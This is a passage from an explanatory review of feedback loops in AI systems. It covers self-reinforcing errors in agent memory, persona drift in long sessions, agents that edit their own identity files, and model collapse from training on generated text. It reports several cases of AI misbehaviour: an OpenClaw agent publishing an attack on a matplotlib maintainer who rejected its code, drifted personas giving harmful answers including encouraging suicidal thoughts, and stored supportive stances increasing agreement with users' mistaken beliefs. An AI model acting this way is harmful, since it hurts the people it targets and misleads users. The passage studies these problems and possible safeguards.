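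The mean was even less representative when one model, Gemma 3 27B, started with one false record out of ten. Ten of its 20 runs ended mostly false and ten ended mostly true, and the mean of 46% fell in the gap between the two groups. A developer who saw only the mean might expect a typical store to be about half wrong, and might judge a remedy by how far it lowered the mean. But a remedy that helps a few stores recover completely could lower the mean as much as one that slightly improves every store.

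If a model started with five true and five false records and always repeated one at random, about 42% of runs would end with between 31% and 51% false records. None of Gemma's 20 runs from an even split ended in that range. This suggests that Gemma agreed with the majority version more often than random copying would, much as a maximiser does in iterated learning.

The first few answers usually settled the outcome. In two Gemma runs on different invented facts, the first draw contained seven false records and one true one. In one run the model answered correctly, and after 150 steps only 7% of the store was false. In the other it repeated the false figure, and the store ended 99.4% false, the highest share possible in a store that keeps its one original true record. In 12 of the study's first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps predicted the outcome.

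Chen and colleagues have no explanation for why this happens so early. Under their equation, a store can still reach either extreme until about step 49. The average change also poorly predicts how a run will end when the false share is high. When stores started at 90% false, four of the five models reduced that share on average, yet between 68% and 82% of their runs ended mostly false.

This also happened with larger models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with nine false records out of ten about an invented fact, the false records took over in all 20 runs. With GPT-4o, they took over in 14 of 20. The researchers had predicted that this would happen in fewer than half of these runs. Developers have since released newer models. The result shows that a store can stay wrong when nothing from outside corrects it. Believing nine records over one is reasonable without other evidence, so this isn't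 proof that Claude reasoned badly.

All these results depend on drawing records at random. Many memory systems instead rank records by similarity to the question. When Chen and colleagues tried this, false records took over in 3% of runs that started 10% false, compared with 53% under random drawing. In runs that started 90% false, ranking raised the figure from 93% to 100%. The ranking returned the same eight records at every step in one test, so the store moved further towards whichever version was already more common. Better ranking by similarity wouldn't have helped, because the true and false records differed only in the answer and matched the question equally well.

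If a system never deletes its records, a falling test score doesn't mean that the correct information is gone, even when most of the records are false. When 90% of the records were false, four models answered correctly 13% to 23% of the time on a single draw. Over eight separate draws, they gave the correct answer at least once for 63% to 75% of the facts.

The planted error limits what these experiments can show about a model's own bias. A model doesn't tend to write a particular wrong digit by itself, whereas the clinic's chatbot might write a cheerful note even after reading eight neutral ones. Suppose the chatbot follows its own default in one note out of five, with that default being cheerful 60% of the time, and copies the tone of a random stored note in the other four. The expected share of cheerful notes then moves towards 60% from any starting point and stops there. It moves slowly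 because the store keeps every old note. If the store starts with ten neutral notes, only about 25% of it will be cheerful after another 150. To go beyond its default, the chatbot would also have to favour the majority tone, as Gemma seems to have done with the figures.

### When notes are rewritten

If a system can overwrite a record, it can lose the correct information altogether. A note can also be wrong from the moment a model writes it, without anyone planting the error. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 unedited notes that models had written about long conversations, and checked whether the conversation up to that point supported each one. Of the 391 notes with a clear verdict, 78 (about one in five) contradicted the conversation or said something it didn't support.

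Some of these notes recorded plans as facts. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy, and the note recorded that she was "actively building" it. Another person had modified a car's engine and suspension and was learning about body modifications, but the note described the body modifications as under way too. Other notes attached a true detail to the wrong thing. A man was learning the violin and had been playing the piano for about four months, but the note recorded that he had spent four months on the violin.

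Liu and Zhao followed notes through four rounds of consolidation by a model. They counted changes in when an event happened and in whether it was planned, uncertain or real. Rewriting made such changes much more common.

| Model and type of change | First version of the notes | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, status of the event | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
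| Qwen, status of the event | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The status figures count any changes toward less certainty as well as changes from "may" to "is", so they don't show that notes always become more certain. The text chains run by Ghafouri and Ferrara, for example, moved in both directions. The set of notes and the instructions to the model also changed between rounds, so the rise can't all be due to repetition. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive for this reason.

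These changes are closer to a model's own bias than a planted digit is, because the models introduced them. The examples of plans becoming activities suggest a bias toward definite statements. Showing that this bias grows would require counting changes in each direction separately and finding that the balance shifts over the rounds.

Models also tend to rely on their notes even when the notes are wrong. When Liu and Zhao replaced a correct note with a distorted one, failures on questions about the distorted detail rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models. Removing the note raised failures by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only that note could answer. The researchers chose questions that depended on the note, so errors would be less frequent in everyday use.

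### The cost of repeated compaction

Even a summary with no false statements can leave out something that matters later. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat this as a problem of rate and distortion, a branch of information theory that studies how much accuracy a compressed message must lose at a given size. Suppose a question has *A* possible answers, the uncertainty about the right one is *H* bits, and the summary can hold *B* bits. If *B* is less than the information needed for the answer, the probability of an error is at least

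(*H* − *B* − 1) / log₂ *A*

With 1,024 equally likely answers, *H* and log₂ *A* are both 10. A summary limited to 4 bits would cause errors at least half the time, however well the model wrote it. Real summaries hold far more than 4 bits, but they have to help answer many possible questions.

A model usually has to write its summary before it receives the question. A clinic's chatbot, for example, might keep the waiting times because they seem important and drop a complaint from the receptionists. If the manager later asks why two receptionists resigned, the summary lacks the detail needed to answer. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude that a system that can fetch the original text will do at least as well as one that can't, and better on questions about what the summary left out.

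Colaco and Lahjouji also predict that when an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries, errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. They expect errors to stay level if the agent can search an archive of the originals. The first prediction doesn't follow from the bound alone. If every round lost a random 10% of the remaining details, a question about one detail would fail 10% of the time after one round, 19% after two and 27% after three, so growth would slow. For errors to accelerate, later rounds must do more damage than earlier ones, perhaps because mistakes in one summary cause further mistakes in the next. Colaco and Lahjouji note that researchers have hardly ever measured this repeated compaction, even though agents do it routinely.

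Repeated compaction can also make a record more one-sided, as in the earlier calculation with favourable and unfavourable details. The bound applies only to how much information survives, not to which side that information favours.

### Lessons that come back after deletion

Agents also store rules about how to work. Suppose the chatbot writes "start reports with the improvement in waiting times" and follows it in ten reports. If someone deletes the rule but keeps the reports, the chatbot may later infer the rule from them and store it again.

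In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for a process in which a faulty lesson influences what an agent does, the system records those actions, and the agent draws a new lesson from the record that repeats the fault. This can happen even if the original lesson isn't present when the agent writes the new one.

Researchers tested agents on household tasks in a text-based game, online shopping and elementary science. Three models each went through ten rounds of practice, with 50 tasks per round. The researchers then froze the memory and measured success on separate tasks. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, agents succeeded on average 53.5% of the time when they stored the full record of their attempts, 49.0% when they stored only lessons and 49.3% when they stored both.

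The title somewhat overstates the case against memory. Agents without any of these stores averaged about 41%, so even lessons alone were better than no memory overall. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout on the science tasks, which succeeded 9.4% of the time without memory and 7.2% with both records and lessons.

Some evidence suggests that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if the agent had drawn it from tasks where it had retrieved a flagged lesson, with a gap of up to 55 percentage points.

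Difficult tasks could explain this link even if later lessons inherit no errors from earlier ones. If the same lessons keep appearing on hard tasks, the old and new ones will both seem harmful even if they are sound. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. A direct test would plant a specific mistake in one lesson, delete that lesson after use, and look for the same mistake in later ones.

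They planted faulty lessons in another experiment but measured only the immediate effect. On 30 tasks with everyday apps, one model succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. With wrong lessons, it completed about one fewer task than with none, so a single use did little harm here. Any serious damage from such lessons would have to come from repeated use or harder settings.

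In the main experiment, the agents wrote the lessons themselves, so any faults in them came from the agents' own judgement. But the researchers tracked success on tasks, not any particular habit or opinion across rounds. The study is therefore evidence that stored conclusions can make an agent less successful, but much weaker evidence that a bias grew.

### Correcting early

In a growing store, a correction lowers the share of false records more when there are few other records. If a store holds nine false records and one true one, adding 15 verified records lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. If the model adds 135 false answers before those 15 records are added, the false share ends at 90%.

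Chen and colleagues compared early, evenly spread and late corrections over 150 steps. Without corrections, false records took over in 7 of 15 runs. With 15 corrections, they took over in 3 runs when the corrections came early, 5 when they were evenly spread and 6 when they came late. With 45 corrections, they took over in 1 run when the corrections came early and in 7 when they came late, and 7 is as many as with no corrections. These numbers are small, but in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule, early corrections also led to the lowest share of false records and late ones to the highest.

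For the clinic, this means carefully checking the first few notes about a new subject instead of reviewing a sample at the end of the year. Early checking may have less of an advantage in a system that favours recent records, because a late correction would have more influence than its share of the stored records.

### Keeping the raw record

Another option is to store what happened and work out the lessons afresh each time. Wang and colleagues built a system that keeps only records of past attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, depending on what worked before, it either shows the agent similar records or uses them to write guidance that it later discards. On average, this system succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, the highest rate among the designs they tested, and needed the fewest model calls.

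Part of that advantage comes from choosing how to use the records. In a closer comparison, agents received the same kind of guidance, and the only difference was whether the system kept it.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
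| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance helped in every case, though how much it helped varied greatly. The remaining records still include actions the agent took because of earlier guidance, so discarding the guidance weakens the feedback loop but does not eliminate it.

A raw record also has to contain something other than the model's conclusions. The archive in Chen and colleagues' experiment was complete and unedited, but nearly everything in it was the model's own answers. At the clinic, the useful archive is the trial report and the staff survey, because even a perfect log of the chatbot's past summaries would preserve its mistakes.

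### Linking notes to their sources

If every note cites the passages behind it, another model can check the note before the system saves it. Liu and Zhao tested this and found that the citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51% in the other. A search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of those notes, so checking only the cited passages would reject many true notes.

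The table shows how three models performed as checkers. Each cell gives the share of unsupported notes the checker accepted, then the share of valid notes it kept. In the last column, the checker was given the wider conversation and a list of everything the evidence had to support. The models used different cut-offs, so comparisons are most reliable within a row.

| Checker | Cited passages only | Wider conversation | Wider conversation and list of claims |
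|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 85%; 90% | 81%; 90% | 77%; 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67%; 84% | 77%; 97% | 59%; 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83%; 95% | 90%; 97% | 88%; 97% |

More context helped Gemma and Llama keep valid notes, but every method accepted more than half of the unsupported ones, probably because a false note often combines true details. In a controlled test, Qwen accepted 65% to 88% of invalid notes when the conversation contained plausible pieces of them, but at most 10% when the researchers replaced those pieces with irrelevant text of the same length.

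More detailed checking can also cause checkers to reject valid notes. When Liu and Zhao asked the checkers to confirm four additional claims, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%. Qwen's hardly changed. A source link still helps a person trace a claim, but an automatic check of the link is weak protection.

Labels that record only where a note came from had mixed effects in Chen and colleagues' store. They cut one model's copying of false records from 80% to 22% but raised another's from 31% to 58%. A label can help only if it indicates how reliable the note is. "From the staff survey" probably does, but "written by the assistant on Tuesday" doesn't distinguish the assistant's correct notes from its mistakes.

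### Why consistency can favour a false majority

One possible safeguard is to reject new notes that contradict existing ones. Lam and colleagues propose a framework that includes a consistency check, along with limits on access and the removal of stale notes. Whether such a check helps depends on what it compares the new note with.

Chen and colleagues tested a simple check that saved an answer only if it agreed with most of the retrieved records. The check helped or made no difference when most of the stored records were true at the start, but it made the outcome worse in all five models when most were false. In further runs with three models, the average final share of false records was 73%, 75% and 93% without the check, and 99.4% for all three with it. Once false records were in the majority, the check accepted further copies of the error and rejected corrections, so a model that would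 sometimes have answered correctly could no longer repair the store.

Practical systems often use additional criteria, such as how recent or useful a note is, and may avoid this failure. The danger is greatest when the system checks a note against others from the same loop. If six notes in the clinic's store call the trial a success, a seventh that mentions the staff's difficulties will look mistaken. Comparing the seventh note with the original trial report would show that a third of the staff did find the system harder to use.

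## Persona drift in long sessions and self-edited identity files

An agent's notes can describe the agent itself as well as its work. The clinic's chatbot might save "I give staff the good news first" beside its note about the booking trial, and read both before writing its next report. A persona is the character, tone and self-description a model presents. Training gives a chatbot a default persona, and a developer can assign another in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Persona drift is a gradual change in a model's persona over a conversation or a series of sessions.

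### What counts as drift

The simplest test is to ask the same question before and during a conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, turn both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compute

drift = 1 − cos(*E*₀, *E*ₜ)

where *E*₀ stands for the first answer, *E*ₜ for the answer at turn *t*, and cos for the cosine of the angle between them. Identical answers score 0. A higher score means that the answer has changed, but it doesn't show in which direction. A cautious chatbot that became cheerful could score the same as one that became gloomy.

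Other researchers have a judge model rate the style of the answers, measure activity inside the network, or compare successive versions of a written self-description. These methods can give different results for the same agent. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), agents with assigned identities gave their name in all 48 test conditions when asked for it. When asked to describe themselves in four sentences, they included the name in only 14. Anyone relying on the descriptions alone might conclude that the agents had lost the name when they still had it.

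### How instructions lose their hold

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of persona drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a model different system prompts, such as always answering in French or always being joyful, and let them talk for eight rounds. To test one copy without disturbing the conversation, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and generated a new answer. A short program scored that answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

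In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, with prompts drawn from a set of 100, the model followed its own prompt less and less and started to follow its partner's. Fading instructions can't fully explain this, because a model that had only lost its instructions would go back to its ordinary style. A copy that takes on its partner's joyfulness must be picking it up from the partner's messages.

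Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to the system prompt. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In one attention component of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share going to the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly over the text, the share would have fallen steadily as the reply grew. The pattern suggests that new messages from the partner reduce attention to the prompt more than the model's own writing does. But Li and colleagues showed only that falling attention and drift occur together, and they present a causal link as a hypothesis.

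Some of the drift may come from confusion about who wrote what. Luo and Laban relabelled the conversation history so that each model saw its own messages marked "self" and the other's marked "partner". This reduced drift in all three models they tested, compared with a standard transcript. It also eliminated "echoing", in which one model gradually mirrors the other.

An assigned persona often fades over a long conversation, and the model's default persona can become more visible as a result. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models stopped following a user's constraints as a conversation got longer and eventually reverted to their usual responses. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models played their roles less faithfully over long dialogues, especially when they also had a task to complete. In dialogues about the persona itself, the quality of their answers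 to general instructions converged to that of the same models with no persona.

### The Assistant Axis

Measuring a return to the default requires some way to locate it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. They averaged the activations for each role, using only answers that a judge model considered sufficiently in character. They then did the same for the model's ordinary answers and calculated

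axis = average for the default Assistant − average for all the roles

A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its default. To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted it while the models were writing. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. Pushed away from the default, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style, much like the late stages of some self-dialogues.

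Lu and colleagues next had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each type of subject. The three models stayed near their default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. Length alone did not explain the drift, since conversations with the same number of turns drifted by different amounts.

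The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The position of a reply therefore seems to depend on the latest message, largely regardless of where the model was before. If every emotional message pushed the model one step further out, the message should have predicted the movement better.

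This counts against the simple explanation that a model drifts because it imitates its own last reply. However, the model's replies could still contribute to drift by changing what the user writes. A warm reply to a lonely person may prompt a more personal message, which then calls for a reply further from the default. Lu and colleagues used only the user's message to predict the position, so they did not measure how much the model's own earlier text added. A more direct test would keep the user's messages fixed and replace the model's replies.

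When a model answered in an assigned role, the further its reply was from the Assistant end, the more harmful its answer to the next question tended to be, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since the demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used "activation capping". If *h* is the activation, *v* the axis and τ the lowest permitted position, the program replaces *h* with

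*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position on the axis. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the limit is 5. A reply at position 3 is 2 below the limit, so the program adds 2*v* and moves it to 5. A reply at position 7 stays as it is. With the best settings, this reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a dangerous role by nearly 60%, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The evidence for conversations that drift gradually is thinner and consists of case studies. In one, capping prevented Llama from encouraging suicidal thoughts in a simulated user.

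### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with a day's work by a coding agent. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, most of them software projects, from 29 people who used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. In their main comparison, they gave 23 models the same Claude Code session of 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points, they copied the recent context, added a personal question about coding, such as which programming language the model liked best, and discarded the copy after the answer so that the questions never entered the session itself.

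A judge model scored each answer from 0 (expresses personal preferences freely) to 3 (disclaims them, as a typical assistant would). As a control, the tested model also answered after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. The table shows part of the range.

| Model | After filler | After the coding session | Drift gap |
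|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (one point only) | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. A small gap doesn't always mean a model kept a cautious style, because Claude Opus 4.1 expressed preferences freely even after the filler. Models from the same company also differed widely. In tests on other sessions with models current in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and close to zero for GPT-6.

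The sessions mainly changed how personally the models talked about themselves and had little effect on what they said they were. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?", compared with 0.63 on questions about the model's relationship with the user. On simple factual questions, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap.

The measured size of the change depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165 with the main judge but −0.116 with another. The negative value would mean a slightly more typical assistant style after real work. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. Response length, which can be measured without a judge, also differed greatly. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote about seven to nine times as much after real sessions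 as after filler.

In most cases the gap appeared early in a session and then stayed roughly level, whereas it should have grown if models drifted by gradually building on their own style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps and reached 0.68 by step 25. Over the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and later declined slightly. The researchers usually supplied only recent text, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but the change from beginning to end was also close to zero when they supplied the full history.

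Compaction didn't reliably reset the style either. Across 169 compactions, the gap fell by an average of 0.03, too little to distinguish from no change. The early onset helps explain this, because a model that shifts within a few steps can shift again soon after a compaction.

Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near their default while coding, but they measured replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could remain a conventional assistant on the task and still answer more personally when the subject changes.

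### Drift from another model's text

The main session came from Claude Code, so models from the other nine organisations were reading a transcript written by another organisation's model. A model that becomes more talkative after reading Claude's messages may be imitating Claude, so this change of persona isn't evidence that a loop amplified the model's own tendencies. Ding and colleagues state that drift caused by a model's own text remains untested for all 23 models.

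Other results suggest that the models respond to the general kind of text in their context. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the style about as much as the correct history did. Claude Code sessions had about twice the effect of Codex sessions on the same Claude model. This could mean that a Claude model responds more strongly to text resembling its own, or only that the Claude Code transcripts were more personal in tone.

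To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give each model the same tasks, then ask it the questions separately after its own transcript, after another model's transcript, and after a neutral rewrite of its own transcript. The change would count as amplification only if it also grew as more of the model's own writing accumulated.

### Restating the persona

Ding and colleagues tried to restore the assistant style by inserting a short exchange after the session. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed a one-line answer to a request for a command. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Similarly structured exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting units, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any orderly interruption would have produced part of the improvement.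 Stating the instruction before the session and again just before the question worked as well as the inserted exchange (2.99).

The effect was still there about 100 messages later. But the reminder nearly gave away the answers to questions such as what kind of code the model found most beautiful, and it also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted. The result is good evidence that a current model will follow a fresh instruction even deep into a session, but weaker evidence that the reminder undid whatever the session had changed.

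Adjusting the activations was less successful. After a coding session, the researchers pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis. Its internal position recovered, but its judged style moved slightly further from a typical assistant's. The method may be at fault, because they adjusted only one layer of the network, and Lu and colleagues found that capping worked only across several. Still, the result shows that an internal measure can return to normal while the visible style does not.

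### Agents that edit their own profiles

In the coding sessions, the written persona stayed the same and only the behaviour changed. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the persona itself. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert without enough water for everyone. Each agent had a fixed original profile and an editable current one, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The characters ranged from a medic who helps the dying to a raider who robs at spearpoint.

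The agents wrote their own memories and scored each for importance from 1 to 10. When the total score passed a threshold, the agent reviewed the most important memories along with both profiles and decided whether to change the current one. It then saw the edited profile on every later turn. A new rule in the profile could therefore affect what the agent did, which events it recorded and how it scored them, all of which fed into its next review.

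In nine pilot runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent, Seraveth, wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The instructions never mentioned self-deception, but they asked agents to compare past and present versions of themselves, which makes self-deception an obvious theme. Seraveth's original profile also included trusting no one fully, "least of all myself", so the new boundary may have extended an existing trait, though one example can't establish a trend.

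The researchers then varied the threshold in three shorter runs, each lasting 40 rounds.

| Threshold for a review | Agents that changed their profile | Average round of first change | Net change in rules protecting others, ruthless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 0 |

Lower thresholds led to earlier and more frequent edits, as expected when agents have more chances to edit. The runs can't show whether edits build on one another, because each of the eight agents that changed its profile did so only once. The best example of repeated editing is Hale, a water trader that revised its profile five times in one pilot run. Hale wrote increasingly elaborate accounts of its own failures and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". In six of the other eight runs, Hale died before its first review, so the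 record over-represents agents that lived long enough to reflect.

The results from Ng and colleagues also call for caution because they used one model, with three random seeds for each pilot condition and a single run for each threshold. They identified the self-deception theme after seeing the data, and no independent raters checked it. They also didn't test agents without a persona, so they couldn't tell which edits the model would have written anyway.

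### Why a ruthless character might add kinder rules

Mire, a ruthless character, started with no moral boundaries. In one pilot run it added five, one of which protected other people. This looks like moral growth, and the hardships of the simulation could have caused it. An agent that watches others die of thirst may reason about what it saw and write rules in response. If so, agents with plenty of water should add fewer such rules.

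The instructions might also have encouraged the change. They told agents that their views might change, and put the old and new profiles side by side on every turn, which suggests a story in which the character develops. The review prompt partly counteracted this by stating that most reflections change nothing. Hiding the original profile during reviews would show how much the comparison matters.

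The rules could instead come from the model's training. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to be helpful and harmless, so a ruthless role has to compete with its default behavior. Mire's kinder rule would then be another case of an assigned character fading, like those in *Persistent Personas?*. The agent could have returned to its default without learning anything in the desert.

Ng and colleagues regard agents without an assigned persona as the essential comparison. But if researchers removed only the persona, the agents would still face scarcity and read the same review prompt. The clearest control would therefore also make water plentiful and the prompt neutral. Any protective rules that still appeared would have to come mainly from the model's default behavior. Researchers could then restore scarcity, the original prompt and the ruthless profile one at a time to see how much each added.

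A kinder rule may not change how an agent behaves. The simulation didn't enforce the agents' boundaries, and the researchers didn't test whether new rules changed the agents' later behavior.

### Identity files in deployed agents

Outside simulations, people already run agents with editable identities. OpenClaw, a program for running always-on personal agents, stores an agent's character in a file named SOUL.md. The standard file includes an invitation for the agent to update it over time. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for the Python library matplotlib. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the agent's file, which included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech".

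The agent's anonymous operator didn't know when those two lines had entered the file. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added or changed others, but he can't rule out that the operator directed the attack. A dated history of the file could have shown who wrote what. Even if the agent had written every line, one file wouldn't be enough to tell a consistent tendency from random edits.

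Developers get little warning of such changes. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another system for personal agents, gives the example of an agent still named "code-reviewer" after its file has turned it into a general assistant. Other agents would keep sending it code to review, and the system's developers acknowledge that they have no mechanism for detecting this. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) denied its 13 OpenClaw agents permission to change their own SOUL.md. That protects the written identity, but the agents' style could still shift as their sessions grew.

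An assistant's manner can also persist through ordinary memories. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), simulated users with mistaken beliefs first talked to either a supportive or a critical assistant. The researchers then tested how often a model with memories of the conversation agreed with those beliefs. With Zep, a commercial memory system, the rate on moral questions was 24.8% after the supportive assistant and 15.7% after the critical one. The researchers infer that Zep had stored the assistant's stance as well as the user's claims. A supportive assistant could make a model that later uses its memories more agreeable, although the memories may also have included the critical assistant's factual corrections.

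A locked identity file is useful only if the model receives it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an OpenClaw agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as someone else. This happened because a software fault left the persona out after the first turn of a session, while keeping the conversation history. The first suspicion had been that the repetitive automatic "heartbeat" checks Paul was answering had gradually displaced the persona.

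Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with 1 to 15 heartbeat checks before a human greeting. When the program sent the persona every time, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the persona only once, 37 of 40 failed, including all ten that had just one check. More checks didn't raise the failure rate, although it was already too high to rise much. The sessions that received the persona every time are more informative, because none failed even after 15 checks.

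The conversation history could maintain the persona for a while. When a lively exchange with a person replaced the automatic heartbeat check, none of 20 sessions lost the persona on the next turn, even without the instructions. The model's earlier replies as Paul seem to have helped it continue as Paul, in a loop that maintained the persona, though a single heartbeat check was usually enough to break the loop.

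The loss could also go unnoticed. In one test, ten agents without the persona instructions received a greeting that didn't mention Paul, and all ten chatted normally. When asked who was speaking, each said it was Claude.

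## Training on generated text: lost variety and a more regular style

Training on generated text changes a model's weights, unlike rereading old replies or notes. When researchers repeat this training over several generations, the generated text usually becomes less varied. The two main causes are chance and sharpening, which affect a model's style differently.

### Losing a phrase by chance

Suppose a developer trains each new version of the clinic's chatbot on 1,000 summaries by the previous version, and on average one summary in a thousand describes the staff as "split down the middle". The probability that 1,000 independent summaries all lack the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they all lack it, later versions may never use the phrase again.

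In other samples the phrase turns up two or three times and becomes more common. If every model reproduces its data exactly, the phrase's average share over many chains stays at 0.1%. But after ten generations, about 84% of the chains have lost it, and in the rest it is about six times as common as at the start. Because these changes are random, an equally rare phrase such as "a resounding success" is just as likely to disappear.

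A larger dataset makes any given phrase more likely to appear, but the rarest phrases can still be missing. In a million summaries, a one-in-a-thousand phrase is almost certain to appear, while a one-in-a-million phrase has a 37% chance of being absent. Real models may lose phrases less completely than this, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, and a phrase missing from the new data can keep some of its earlier probability.

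### Sharpening

Sharpening occurs when the sampling method favours already likely options. Suppose a model chooses one of two wordings 60% of the time. If each generation samples at a temperature of 0.8 and the next learns the resulting frequencies exactly, that share grows to 62% after one round, 69% after three, 78% after five and 98% after ten. Rare options shrink faster. In a two-way choice, a wording with a 0.1% share falls to 0.018% in a single round.

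Many programs also use a cut-off called top-p. At a top-p of 0.95, the program samples only from the most likely words that together account for 95% of the probability, which removes rare words even at a temperature of 1. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how low temperatures and tight cut-offs remove rare text from the next training set.

### The original warning

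*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention. In its theory, if each model trains only on its predecessor's output and reproduces it perfectly, chance alone will eventually leave the chain producing a single outcome over and over. The probability that a particular outcome is the one that remains equals its share at the start. The theory also includes errors from models that can't represent the data accurately and from training procedures that fit it imperfectly.

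In one language experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each generation of the model wrote a continuation for every passage in the original dataset, and the next generation trained on these continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations wrote more text that the first model rated as highly likely, but also some that it would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

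The researchers in this experiment generated the text with beam search, which follows the five most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing words at random. This is a strong form of sharpening, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chance. Ordinary sampling might have narrowed the text more slowly.

### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

Old web pages don't disappear when a new model comes out, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch on either that collection alone or all the collections so far, including the original. Error on held-out stories rose over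 the generations when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

Accumulation also gave the later models more data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran chains with equally large but entirely generated datasets. Error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

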